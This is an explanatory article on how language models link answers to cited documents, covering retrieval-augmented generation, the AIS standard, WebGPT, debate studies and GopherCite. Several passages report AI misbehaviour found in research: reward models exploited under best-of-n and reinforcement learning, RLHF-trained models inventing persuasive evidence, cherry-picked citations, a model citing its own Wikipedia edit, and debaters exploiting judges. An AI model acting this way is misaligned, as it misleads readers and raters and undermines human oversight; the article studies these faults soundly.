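# Linking generated answers to supporting documents: WebGPT, the Differentiable Search Index and later attribution methods

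## What it means for a document to support an answer

In research on language models, attribution means linking a statement generated by a model to a document offered as support for it. The link usually appears in the answer as a citation, such as a number, a web link or a quoted passage that points the reader to a page. Most of this research is recent. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) found 134 relevant papers in a February 2025 literature search, 96 of them from 2024.

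Attribution exists because generated answers are hard to check. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it produces an answer by predicting one word after another. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If asked when the lighthouse at Carrow Head (an invented place) changed from oil to electric light, the model may reply "in 1931", which reads equally well whether the year is right or wrong.

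When an answer cites no sources, a reader who wants to check a claim has to research it from scratch. So do raters, whom developers pay to compare answers so that a model can learn from their preferences. In *WebGPT*, a paper on an OpenAI system that browses the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe this research as difficult and subjective, and note that it often takes expertise even with a search engine. Their raters found subtle false statements so hard to spot that the team never directly tested whether WebGPT made fewer of them than GPT-3, the model it was built on.

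When an answer cites a page, the rater only has to judge whether the page supports the sentence, not establish when the lamp at Carrow Head changed. Nakano and colleagues argue that support is easier to judge than truth, and easier to write clear rules for, so raters agree more often and the developer needs less data. However, a supported sentence can still be false. The researchers also worry that citations make an answer look more authoritative and so lead people to rely on it too much, which could presumably happen even if nobody opens the page.

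"Attribution" can mean linking an answer to supporting documents, as it does here, or tracing a model's behaviour back to the training examples that influenced it. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) covers both, though they are separate subjects.

### Retrievers and retrieval-augmented generation

A retriever, such as a web search engine, picks documents from a collection in response to a query. The older technique uses an inverted index, a table that lists the documents containing each word. A dual encoder instead turns the query and each document into separate vectors (lists of numbers) and returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's. For a query about "electric light", it can return a page about "electrification" that plain word matching might miss.

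Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, puts a retriever in front of a language model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and had a dual encoder pick the best few for each question. A generator, a model of 400 million parameters, then read the question joined to a passage and produced an answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

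p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the retriever gives a weight of 0.6 to a local museum's page on Carrow Head and 0.4 to a general article on lighthouses that never mentions the place. The generator assigns "1931" a probability of 0.9 given the museum page and 0.5 given the general article. The formula then gives a total of (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. More than a quarter of that total comes from the general article, which doesn't contain the date, so the generator's parameters must already have held some information about the year.

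In the form of retrieval-augmented generation now common, the developer puts the retrieved passages into the model's prompt and instructs it to rely on them alone. This produces an answer and a handful of passages, but doesn't link individual sentences to specific passages. Schreieder and colleagues point out that attribution requires an additional mechanism to produce the references.

The survey also groups approaches by how they obtain documents. Of the 126 that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before the model writes, and 18% look for sources after the answer is finished, which is called post-hoc attribution. In another 20% the user supplies the documents, and in the remaining 4% the model decides while writing whether to search. A further 25 approaches rely only on what the model has stored in its parameters, and most of that work only measures how well existing models do.

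Retrieval requires storage and computation, and researchers remain interested in doing without it. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to distil retrieved information into a trained memory, so that a model can reuse it without another search. A citation would then seem to have nothing to point to, unless the system separately records where each fact came from.

### Four questions about one citation

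Suppose the answer now reads "Carrow Head lighthouse changed from oil to electric light in 1931" and cites a page called "A Short History of Carrow Head" on the museum's website. A sceptical reader could ask whether the page exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether it is correct, and whether the model used it. People often use a word like "grounded" to cover all four questions, but a citation can pass some of these checks and fail others.

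**Does the document exist?** A model working from its parameters alone can produce a title and web address by predicting plausible text, so the document it cites may not exist. The answer may well be correct anyway. Li and colleagues report a 2023 test by Zuccon and colleagues in which ChatGPT gave correct or partly correct answers about 50.6% of the time, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed. The 14% figure comes from an early chatbot recalling references from memory, and shouldn't be assumed to hold for systems that search. WebGPT, for instance, could add a quotation to its references only if the quoted text occurred on the page it had open. Existence is the easiest of the four checks, since a program can usually fetch a page without anyone having to interpret it.

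Suppose an answer states that a harbour light changed from oil to electricity in 1931, and cites a real museum page that says, "In 1931 the harbour board voted to replace the oil lamp with an electric one." The page reports only the vote, so a careful reader would not agree that, according to the page, the light changed that year. The statement may still be true if the work was finished that winter, but the page doesn't support it. Near misses like this are harder to catch than an invented page because the name, the year and the lamp all match. They also seem to be typical. Nakano and colleagues found that the false statements WebGPT introduced itself were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining material, and seldom wild inventions. Later benchmarks score support with citation recall, the share of statements that their cited documents fully support, and citation precision, the share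 of citations that contribute to that support.

**Is the document right?** Change the page once more, so that it reads "the light went electric in 1931", but let the volunteer who typed it have misread a ledger that gives 1934. Now the page exists and supports the statement, and the statement is false. WebGPT supplied a less innocent case. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and it had unreliable sources to quote. (The team picked this example to display a failure; on the same test set WebGPT was more truthful overall than GPT-3.)

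Accurate pages can also mislead if the model selects them badly. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick, because raters reward references they find convincing. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and questions more contested. If one museum page gives 1931 and three give 1934, an answer of 1931 that cites the first page would pass any test of whether the cited page supports the answer. Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as a possible remedy, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

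**Did the model use it?** Even if the page exists, supports the sentence and is correct, the model may not have used it. It may have seen the year so often in training that it would answer "1931" even if the page were edited to read 1934. The citation would still help a reader check the date, but it would be wrong as an account of where the answer came from. A model can also use a page that doesn't support its answer, as when it misreads the sentence about the harbour board.

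Lewis and colleagues found some early evidence of answers that did not come straight from the documents. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy spans of text would have scored zero on these questions. The researchers note that a passage can hold a useful clue without holding the answer, so the 11.8% is not a clean measure of memory.

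The researchers also tested a second version of their system, in which the generator can reweigh the passages at every word. They had it write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. When it reached the title *The Sun Also Rises*, it put much more weight on the passage that mentions the novel. One word later, the weights were nearly even across the passages. A generator with no passages could also complete the title when given its opening words. So within a few words the system switched from relying on a document to relying on what it had memorized in training, and a single citation at the end of the sentence would not show the switch.

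The usual name for this property is citation faithfulness, and experimenters test it by removing or altering the cited document and checking whether the answer changes. Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean support, which causes much confusion. The property matters to someone who takes citations as an explanation of the model's behaviour, or who expects a corrected page to lead to a corrected answer, but someone who only wants to know about the lamp can ignore it.

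### The "according to" standard

Raters need an exact rule for deciding whether a page supports an answer. Much of this research uses Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021 and which raters apply in two steps.

The statement must first be understandable in context. "It changed over in 1931" passes if the question was only about Carrow Head. If the conversation has covered two lighthouses and a railway, the rater can't tell what "it" refers to, so there is no definite claim to compare with a source. The rater then puts "according to" and the name of the source in front of the statement: "According to *A Short History of Carrow Head*, the Carrow Head lighthouse changed from oil to electric light in 1931." The statement is attributable if a reader of the source would agree with that sentence.

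The cited text must support the whole statement. If the sentence about the lamp also said "the first on that coast to do so", a page that gives only the date would no longer be enough. It therefore matters where one statement ends and the next begins. Li and colleagues formally define an answer as a series of statements s₁ to sₙ, where each statement sᵢ has its own set Cᵢ of cited passages from a collection. In practice, each sentence counts as one statement, so a sentence that makes two claims fails as a whole if only one is supported.

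The size of the cited text also affects how much work it takes to check an answer, though not whether the text supports it. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of studies cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite single sentences. A citation to a 300-page history of British lighthouses might satisfy AIS and still take the reader an afternoon to check.

AIS deliberately does not assess whether a source is accurate or of good quality. A statement copied from a hoax site is fully attributable to that site. AIS also does not test how the model arrived at a statement, so a source that someone attached afterwards can pass as easily as one the model read first. These omissions make the standard workable, because a rater who knows nothing about the subject can apply it in a minute or two, and two such raters will often agree. But a high AIS score shows only that an answer matches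 its sources. Treating it as a measure of accuracy assumes that the sources are sound.

### Where the idea came from

*Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a research proposal from Google, set out the programme that both WebGPT and the Differentiable Search Index draw on. It argues that people with questions would like to ask an expert, and that neither of the tools then available met this need. A search engine returns a list of pages and leaves the reader to find the answer in them. A language model responds in prose, but the paper calls such models dilettantes, mainly because they cannot justify what they write by referring to documents in their training text.

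Metzler and colleagues argued that a language model learns relations between words, so it can learn the assertion that the sky is blue. It doesn't learn which documents contain that assertion, because it was never trained to predict document identifiers. They therefore proposed a "corpus model", which would learn relations among words and documents together and could output either. This single model would replace a search engine's index, retriever and ranker. For the query "what are the health benefits and risks of red wine", it would write a coherent answer covering both sides and refer to source material, much as a good Wikipedia article links its factual claims to primary sources.

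The paper describes two ways to produce citations. A developer could train the model to generate text and references jointly, or add a separate "learning to cite" task to an ordinary language model. The separate task looked easier, but the paper warns that disconnecting the writing from the citing may produce answers and references that don't fit together. Beyond support, the paper says a good response should draw on authoritative sources, show where its information came from and represent a range of perspectives. The first and third requirements concern the quality of sources, which AIS does not assess.

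Nobody had built such a system when the proposal appeared, and the two projects that followed each took up a part of it. Nakano and colleagues credit the paper with suggesting that references could help people evaluate factual accuracy. They kept the cited answer but used Microsoft's Bing for retrieval instead of a corpus model. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022), a group that included three of the proposal's four authors, kept the corpus model but dropped the written answer. The model in *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index* stores a collection of documents in its parameters and responds to a question with the identifier, or docid, of a relevant document.

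## WebGPT: collecting quotes while browsing

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web through a text-only browser, copy passages from the pages it visits, and write answers from them. Earlier work, such as retrieval-augmented generation, focused mostly on improving the retriever. Nakano and colleagues left retrieval to Bing, which already worked well and covered recent pages. They trained the model to choose queries, decide which results to open and select what to keep, as a person using a search engine does. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

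### One question about crows

An episode is the run of actions that begins with a question and ends with an answer. Nakano and colleagues print one moment from an episode about the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" The model has searched for the topic, opened a page called "Gifts From Crows", quoted a sentence from it and gone back to the search results. It now has to choose its fifth action. The model doesn't see a web page as a person would. It receives a written summary of the browser's state, with these parts:

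| Part of the summary | Content at this moment |
|---|---|
| Question | The question about crows |
| Quotes | One sentence from "Gifts From Crows", with the page's title and domain |
| Past actions | Search, click, quote, back |
| Title | Search results for the model's query |
| Scrollbar | The position on the page, from 0 to 11 |
| Text | Two search results with short extracts: a guide to befriending crows, and the page the model has already opened |
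| Actions left | 96 |
| Next action | Blank, for the model to fill in |

The model fills the blank with a single command. It can send a query to Bing, click on a numbered link, find a phrase in the page, scroll up or down, jump to the top, go back, quote a passage or stop. If it writes anything else, nothing happens, but the attempt still uses up an action.

A program then carries out the command and writes a new summary, and the model starts again from that summary alone. This is what the researchers mean by a fresh context at each step. The model no longer has the rest of the "Gifts From Crows" page, which it was reading two steps earlier. It has the sentence it quoted and a list of its past actions, so its quotes serve as notes as well as references. If the page also explained what to feed crows and the model didn't quote that part, it would have to reopen the page to use it.

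When the model issues the quote command, the program looks for the quoted text on the current page, ignoring capitalization and spacing. To save space, the model may give only the first and last words of a long passage. If the program finds the text, it records the passage with the page's title and domain. It doesn't check whether the passage is relevant or the page is reliable.

Browsing stops when the model issues the command to answer, uses up its actions (100 in the main evaluations) or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotes. The model can also end browsing by marking the question as nonsense or controversial, in which case it writes no answer. Otherwise, as long as it has at least one quote, the program shows it the question followed by the numbered quotes, and the model writes an answer that cites them by number. It can't look at the pages again, so for the crow question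 it would have only the sentence about crows giving gifts to humans and anything it quoted afterwards.

The model can still draw on what GPT-3 learned in training, so its answer may contain information that is in none of the quotes. The environment also doesn't check the citation numbers. The model could put [1] after a sentence unrelated to the first quote, and a human rater would have to notice the error.

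Two more rules stop the model from simply finding someone else's answer. The program removes search results and links that lead to Reddit or Quora, and it blocks any page that shares ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

### From copying people to scoring answers

A model trained only on ordinary text can't use the browser's commands. Contractors therefore answered 6,209 questions using a graphical version of the same browser, and the researchers recorded every action. They then trained GPT-3 to predict the person's command at each step, a method called behaviour cloning. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes, so all of them together took roughly 1,550 hours.

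Cloning trains a model to imitate the contractors, so it is unlikely to make the model much better than they are. The researchers therefore collected 21,548 comparisons, in which a rater read two answers to the same question, each with quotes, and chose the better one or called them equal. Fifty-six contractors did all of this work, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree. The five busiest supplied about half of the data, so a handful of people greatly influenced what WebGPT learned to treat as a good answer.

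A developer can't hire someone to read every answer a model produces during training. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to predict what raters would prefer. WebGPT's reward model reads a question and an answer with its references, and outputs one number. The numbers work like Elo ratings in chess, where only the gap between two players matters. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

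probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, this gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. So if one answer about crows scores 1.4 and another 0.4, the reward model predicts that raters would choose the first about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.4 and 10.4 would give the same prediction. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, with a tie counting as half a preference for each answer. The researchers used about 16,000 comparisons for this training and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

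The first of two ways to use the finished reward model is reinforcement learning. The browsing model runs through whole episodes, receives the reward model's score at the end of each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The researchers subtracted a penalty when the model differed too much from the cloned version, because a model trained to raise its score can find answers that the reward model overrates.

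Best-of-n, also called rejection sampling, needs no further training. The cloned model answers the same question n times, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. WebGPT used n = 64 for the model with 175 billion parameters, 16 for the one with 13 billion, and 4 for the one with 760 million.

Best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the large model's best-of-64 answers to those of the plain cloned model 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning, they preferred the model's answers to the cloned model's only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. The final WebGPT models therefore leave out reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-n did better partly because 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model chooses among the answers after the browsing is done. They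 also note that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from cloned and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier to exploit through reinforcement learning than through best-of-n.

Best-of-n can exploit a reward model too. The winner out of 64 is partly the best answer and partly the one whose quality the reward model most overestimates. To allow for this, the researchers trained a second reward model on separate data and used it to judge the first one's choices. They sampled N answers to a question, ranked them from worst to best with the first model, and then estimated how good a best-of-n answer would be:

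estimated score = Σ from i = n to N of [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × V(i)

Here V(i) is the second model's score for the answer ranked i-th, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that this answer would rank highest among n answers drawn at random from the N. With four answers and n = 2, the worst answer can never rank highest, and the other three do so with chances of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimate matched human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expect it to become too optimistic if n is large enough, because the search would eventually find answers that both reward models score too highly.

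### What the raters judged

Each comparison followed a seven-step procedure and took about ten minutes:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy each reference is, if the answer relies on it.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with how well supported and how relevant it is.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
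6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they contain, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

Raters did no research of their own. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. AIS does not exempt common knowledge or require the source to be reliable.

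For the overall rating, the instructions ranked unsupported information as the most important factor, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question, whether it added anything helpful, and coherence. Coherence included citation errors, so a misplaced citation number mattered less than an unsupported claim. Irrelevant information usually ranked last.

Training used very little of this detail. For most of the project, raters had to complete all seven steps only 10% of the time, and otherwise only the final rating was required. The reward model learned only from that rating, and the researchers merged "much better" with "better". Training it to predict some of the other ratings as well didn't significantly improve its accuracy. So the reward model never received a direct signal that a particular sentence lacked support, and had to learn from thousands of overall ratings that raters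 disliked such sentences.

Two raters agreed on which answer was better 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Raters choosing at random would agree about half the time. The raters still disagreed often, though much of the disagreement may have been about how useful the answers were rather than whether the sources supported them.

### Preference results and what they leave out

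Nakano and colleagues tested the largest WebGPT model in three main ways. In the first, raters compared its answers with answers that the contractors had written using the same browser, on questions kept out of training. Following the seven-step procedure, the raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time. A model that only copied people should not be preferred more than 50% of the time, so the researchers credit the human feedback for the difference. On factual accuracy alone, the model and the contractors were about equal.

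The second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers. Because Reddit answers rarely cite anything, the researchers removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new raters, gave them short instructions and asked them to look up any claim that wasn't obvious. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The best earlier system's answers had been preferred 23% of the time, though it used much less computation. Nakano and colleagues trust the first test more, because answers without references are hard to fact-check and the raters may have recognized WebGPT's style. People also come to the forum for original explanations, which the raters weren't looking for.

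The third test used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Human raters judged 75% of WebGPT's answers true, and 54% both true and informative. The other true answers avoided error without telling the reader much. GPT-3 also gave answers like this, replying "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when prompted to be helpful. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens (word fragments), which left about 3% of them empty, and they counted empty answers as true. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures but did worse than people.

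A smaller experiment used trivia questions with short answers. GPT-3 got 58.7% right on its own, and 69.5% when it could read what the cloned WebGPT model had written. On questions that didn't overlap with the training data, the figures were 39.0% and 52.4%, so browsing contributed information.

None of these results measures how often a WebGPT citation supports the sentence it follows. The raters' marks on individual claims could have provided that figure, but the paper doesn't report it. The 19,578 comparisons that OpenAI released contain the questions, quotes, answers and overall preferences, but not the marks. The Reddit test couldn't measure support because the raters saw no citations.

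### Five references, two cited

Nakano and colleagues print one full answer to a randomly chosen question about why we decided that certain words were "bad". The answer has six sentences and a list of five references from a Vermont Public Radio page, a University of Virginia news site and the language-learning company Babbel. The text cites only references 2 and 3, both passages from the radio page.

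The sources support the three cited sentences well. One states that there is no single answer, because each word has its own history and its meaning varies between cultures and families. The radio page makes almost the same point, but describes a single answer as hard to give. Another sentence lists the subjects that bad words tend to refer to, and everything in it appears in the quote. The last sentence, about strong emotions, is nearly copied from its source.

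Of the other references, the first introduces a guest on the radio programme and supports nothing in the answer. The Virginia and Babbel passages are relevant, since both discuss taboo subjects, but the answer never cites them. A reader who looks only at the list would think the answer draws on three websites, but all of its citations lead to one. The answer also lists bad words better than it explains why they are bad, which was the question.

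People also repeat errors from their sources. The contractor's answer to the same question cites all three of its references, but it repeats Dictionary.com's claim that certain racist comparisons go back "hundreds of centuries". The source fully supports the sentence, but the claim can't be right because it would put the comparisons in the Stone Age.

Two other groups later checked how well WebGPT cites, using answers that OpenAI had published. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023), Chen, Xu and colleagues had three annotators compare each sentence of WebGPT's answers to 100 ELI5 questions with the passages it had collected. Of 649 sentences, the passages fully supported 95%, partially supported 2% and did not support 3%. When other models wrote answers from the same passages, the fully supported share was 85% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Alpaca, a much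 smaller open model. The researchers suggest that WebGPT did better because its training had included writing from passages.

Chen and colleagues compared each sentence with the whole set of passages, so a sentence that cited the wrong passage would still pass. The other check comes from *WebGLM* (2023), a paper on a rival system. Its 15 raters, who had master's degrees, scored the citations in WebGPT's answers to 272 published questions and took off marks for wrong or missing ones. The largest WebGPT averaged 2.84 out of 3, while Perplexity, an early commercial answer engine, got 2.51. The high score is more believable because the raters worked for a competitor.

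This evidence suggests that WebGPT rarely misreported its quotes, at least on questions like those it was trained on. It doesn't show how WebGPT chose the quotes.

### The case for references, and its weak points

Nakano and colleagues plausibly argue that references make raters' feedback more accurate and less noisy, but they don't test this in the paper. The 73% agreement rate is for overall preference, and they report no comparable figure for raters who worked without references.

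The WebGPT paper also claims a gain in transparency, because anyone can inspect the whole browsing record to see how the model arrived at an answer, and readers can follow the references. This seems right, and the record offers more than a list of sources because it includes the search results that the model didn't use. But the rating procedure didn't use the record. Raters read the answer and its references, with no step for checking what the model had left out.

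That gap allows cherry-picking. When a model cites the one museum page that gives 1931 and leaves out the three that give 1934, the rater doesn't see the missing pages, and they aren't in the reward model's input. If the model had quoted all four and written that the evidence was mixed, the rater might have found the answer less useful, so training can reward the worse answer.

Best-of-n could make this worse. If only 5% of the model's attempts produced a one-sided answer of this kind, the chance of getting at least one in 64 attempts would be 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If the reward model also scored one-sided answers highest, best-of-64 would nearly always select one. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fault that is rare in single answers can become common after selection.

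OpenAI warned in its announcement of WebGPT that citing sources will eventually not be enough to judge whether an answer is accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives some support to this worry. It describes models that had to argue for their answers to questions about a text. Models made up evidence both with and without training on human feedback, but people found the trained model's inventions more convincing. Some arguments for wrong answers also used selected real fragments of the text, and even people who checked these arguments against the passage found them hard to catch. These observations come from reading examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

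A model's evidence can be one-sided even when the model has no incentive to persuade anyone. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each document a score between −1 and 1 for the side it supports. For the Carrow Head lighthouse, one page supports 1931 (+1) and three support 1934 (−1 each), so the average over all the pages is −0.5. An agent that opens only the first page, which supports 1931, gets +1. The researchers had two open models search through medical studies on 200 review questions, and changed only the order in which the studies appeared. Showing the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones moved the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24. Reports written after either search could still have cited every study correctly.

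### Accepting the question's assumptions

WebGPT tends to accept a question's assumptions, which Nakano and colleagues saw as an early sign of cherry-picking. They tested this with 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions, writing a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the belief that a worm cut in half becomes two worms, the sceptical question was whether this could really happen, the neutral one was whether it does, and the affirming one was how many worms you can make from one. All three WebGPT models answered every question. The researchers checked the central claims in each answer and marked the answer inaccurate if more than about a quarter of those claims were hard to verify.

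Affirming questions drew inaccurate answers more often than the other two kinds. But the researchers also recorded whether each answer endorsed or rejected the belief, and found no clear sign that the question's wording affected this. All three models rejected the beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the largest model did so most. The result is therefore weaker than the paper's general statement that WebGPT usually accepts a question's assumptions. Nakano and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and 20 topics could hardly support a stronger claim.

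They also asked the cloned model "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and four described some other named culture. Eight noted that there is no standard wedding, but two of these meant no standard *American* wedding, and the reward model gave one of those two the highest score of all 64. This is a small case study, but it shows a reward model favouring an answer with an assumption that wasn't in the question.

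Later systems show the same tendency. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited commercial research agents and found that between 54.7% and 94.8% of their answers to debate questions were one-sided, depending on the product. GPT-5's research mode gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" wording of the same debate.

Nakano and colleagues add that relying too much on cited answers is most dangerous for unfamiliar kinds of questions, where WebGPT can make more mistakes than a person would. They also point out that a model with wider access to the web could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only search and follow existing links. But if a model did this by chance, reinforcement learning would probably encourage it, since the claim would look well supported to a rater.

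### Would evidence from both sides help?

Nakano and colleagues propose debate as a remedy for cherry-picking, an idea that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. If one model leaves out the three pages that give 1934, the other has an incentive to quote them, so the judge no longer depends on one model's selection.

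*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports perhaps the closest test of this on arguments with citations. The test used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o received reference sources and argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, citing their evidence. In the other condition, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half of the time. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. They could ask the models questions, and they gave an answer before and after the discussion.

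Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was about 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream views, but too small among the sceptics to rule out chance.

The study also shows how much a one-sided case with citations can mislead a judge. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49.3% of these sessions. In the 83 sessions where the judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 74.7% of judges changed to the right answer. The adviser was persuasive in both directions, and the judges had only a limited ability to tell whether the adviser was right.

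This comparison probably overstates the advantage of debate, because the alternative it tests is worse than a system like WebGPT would be. Rahman and colleagues assigned the adviser's side at random, whereas a model that answers questions normally tries to give the right answer. The study also has no condition in which one model presents the evidence on both sides, which would use fewer resources than a debate and might work as well.

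In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models and different subjects. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known technologies. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Weaker language models had mixed results as judges. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The difference between human and model judges is relevant to systems like WebGPT, where people supply the comparisons but a reward model picks the answer.

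Both studies instructed models to debate without training them to do so. Nakano and colleagues had proposed training models to debate, and there is less evidence on that. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly) than a standard method that uses a model's feedback. Nobody seems to have published the experiment needed for WebGPT, which would train models to search the web for evidence on both sides and then measure whether their cited answers represent that evidence more fairly.

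## GopherCite: answers tied to verbatim quotes

At about the same time as WebGPT, DeepMind researchers built GopherCite, a version of their 280-billion-parameter model Gopher that answers a question with a short claim and one passage copied from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested it mainly on whether its quotes supported its claims. The system sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged, and the model reads long extracts from the results instead of browsing.

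DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), compares GopherCite with plain Gopher on the question of how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. The 1936 date was false, and nothing in the answer indicated that. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980.

In GopherCite, a program checks that the quote appears on the page, and human raters judge whether it supports the claim. The quote command in WebGPT made the same check as the program, but WebGPT's answers could still attach a quote to the wrong sentence. GopherCite writes the claim and its quote together, so it is clear which passage is meant to support which claim.

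### How the program keeps a quote exact

GopherCite writes every answer in a fixed format:

`%<claim>%(document title)%[quote]%`

For the invented lighthouse at Carrow Head, an answer might be:

`%<In 1934.>%(A Short History of Carrow Head)%[The light went electric in 1934.]%`

At each step, a language model gives every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. GopherCite's program follows the punctuation marks to tell which part of the format the model has reached, and applies a different rule in each part:

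1. Inside the claim, the model may write any token.
2. Inside the title, it may only copy the title of a document it has been given.
3. Inside the quote, it may only start a passage from the documents, continue the passage it has started, or close the quote.
4. After the quote, it may write anything again.

The program enforces a rule by setting the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. This is called constrained decoding. Suppose the museum page contains the sentence about 1934, but 1931 appeared more often in Gopher's training data. After "The light went electric in", Gopher might give 1931 a probability of 60%, 1934 a probability of 30%, and the mark that closes the quote 5%. Only 1934 continues the sentence on the page, so the program removes every token except 1934 and the closing mark. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add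 up to one, so 1934 rises to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%, and the closing mark to 14%.

An error can still get into the claim, which the model writes first and without restriction. If the claim says "In 1931", the model can attach an exact quote that contradicts it.

Without the constraint, the largest model copied its quotes exactly about 75% of the time after its first round of training. The program was an incomplete prototype, so the researchers still had to penalize misquotes, wrong titles and empty quotes during reinforcement learning.

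Newer models still misquote. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply almost the same rule to answers that mix free text with quotes in square brackets. They had aircraft maintenance in mind, where paraphrasing an approved manual may not count as following it. In technical subjects, fewer than 40% of quotes were exact with existing methods that leave the model to copy the text itself. With the constraint, nearly all quotes were exact, though the answers were somewhat less fluent. The constraint applies only inside the brackets, so it does not check figures the model gives in its own words.

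### Training on ratings of support

Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quote and the title of the quoted page. They marked whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply, and whether it was *supported*, meaning the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred. Raters were not supposed to look anything up, but they had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. This makes the standard stricter than AIS, under which a false statement passes if its source supports it.

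Raters could judge an answer to be supported by its quote but not plausible, or plausible but not supported. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. The quote contained the same claim, but the claim doesn't explain why the seeds are there, and raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible. Asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the team. Raters marked this answer as plausible but not supported, presumably because the quote mentions neither the county nor the river.

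Unlike OpenAI, Menick and colleagues had no human demonstrations to start from. They showed Gopher a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers, and contractors picked out the good ones. Training then went through these stages:

- **Supervised training.** The researchers trained Gopher on about 5,000 answers that raters had marked as both supported and plausible. They stopped after only 60 updates, to keep the model's answers varied.
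- **Reward model.** A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, learned from 33,242 comparisons to predict which answer raters would prefer. It also learned to predict whether they would mark an answer as both supported and plausible, and the two tasks counted equally.
- **Reranking.** The system generates up to 64 answers, each from a single search result, and returns the one with the highest reward score. This is the same best-of-n method that WebGPT used.
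- **Reinforcement learning.** The researchers also trained the model to raise its reward score, as OpenAI did with WebGPT.

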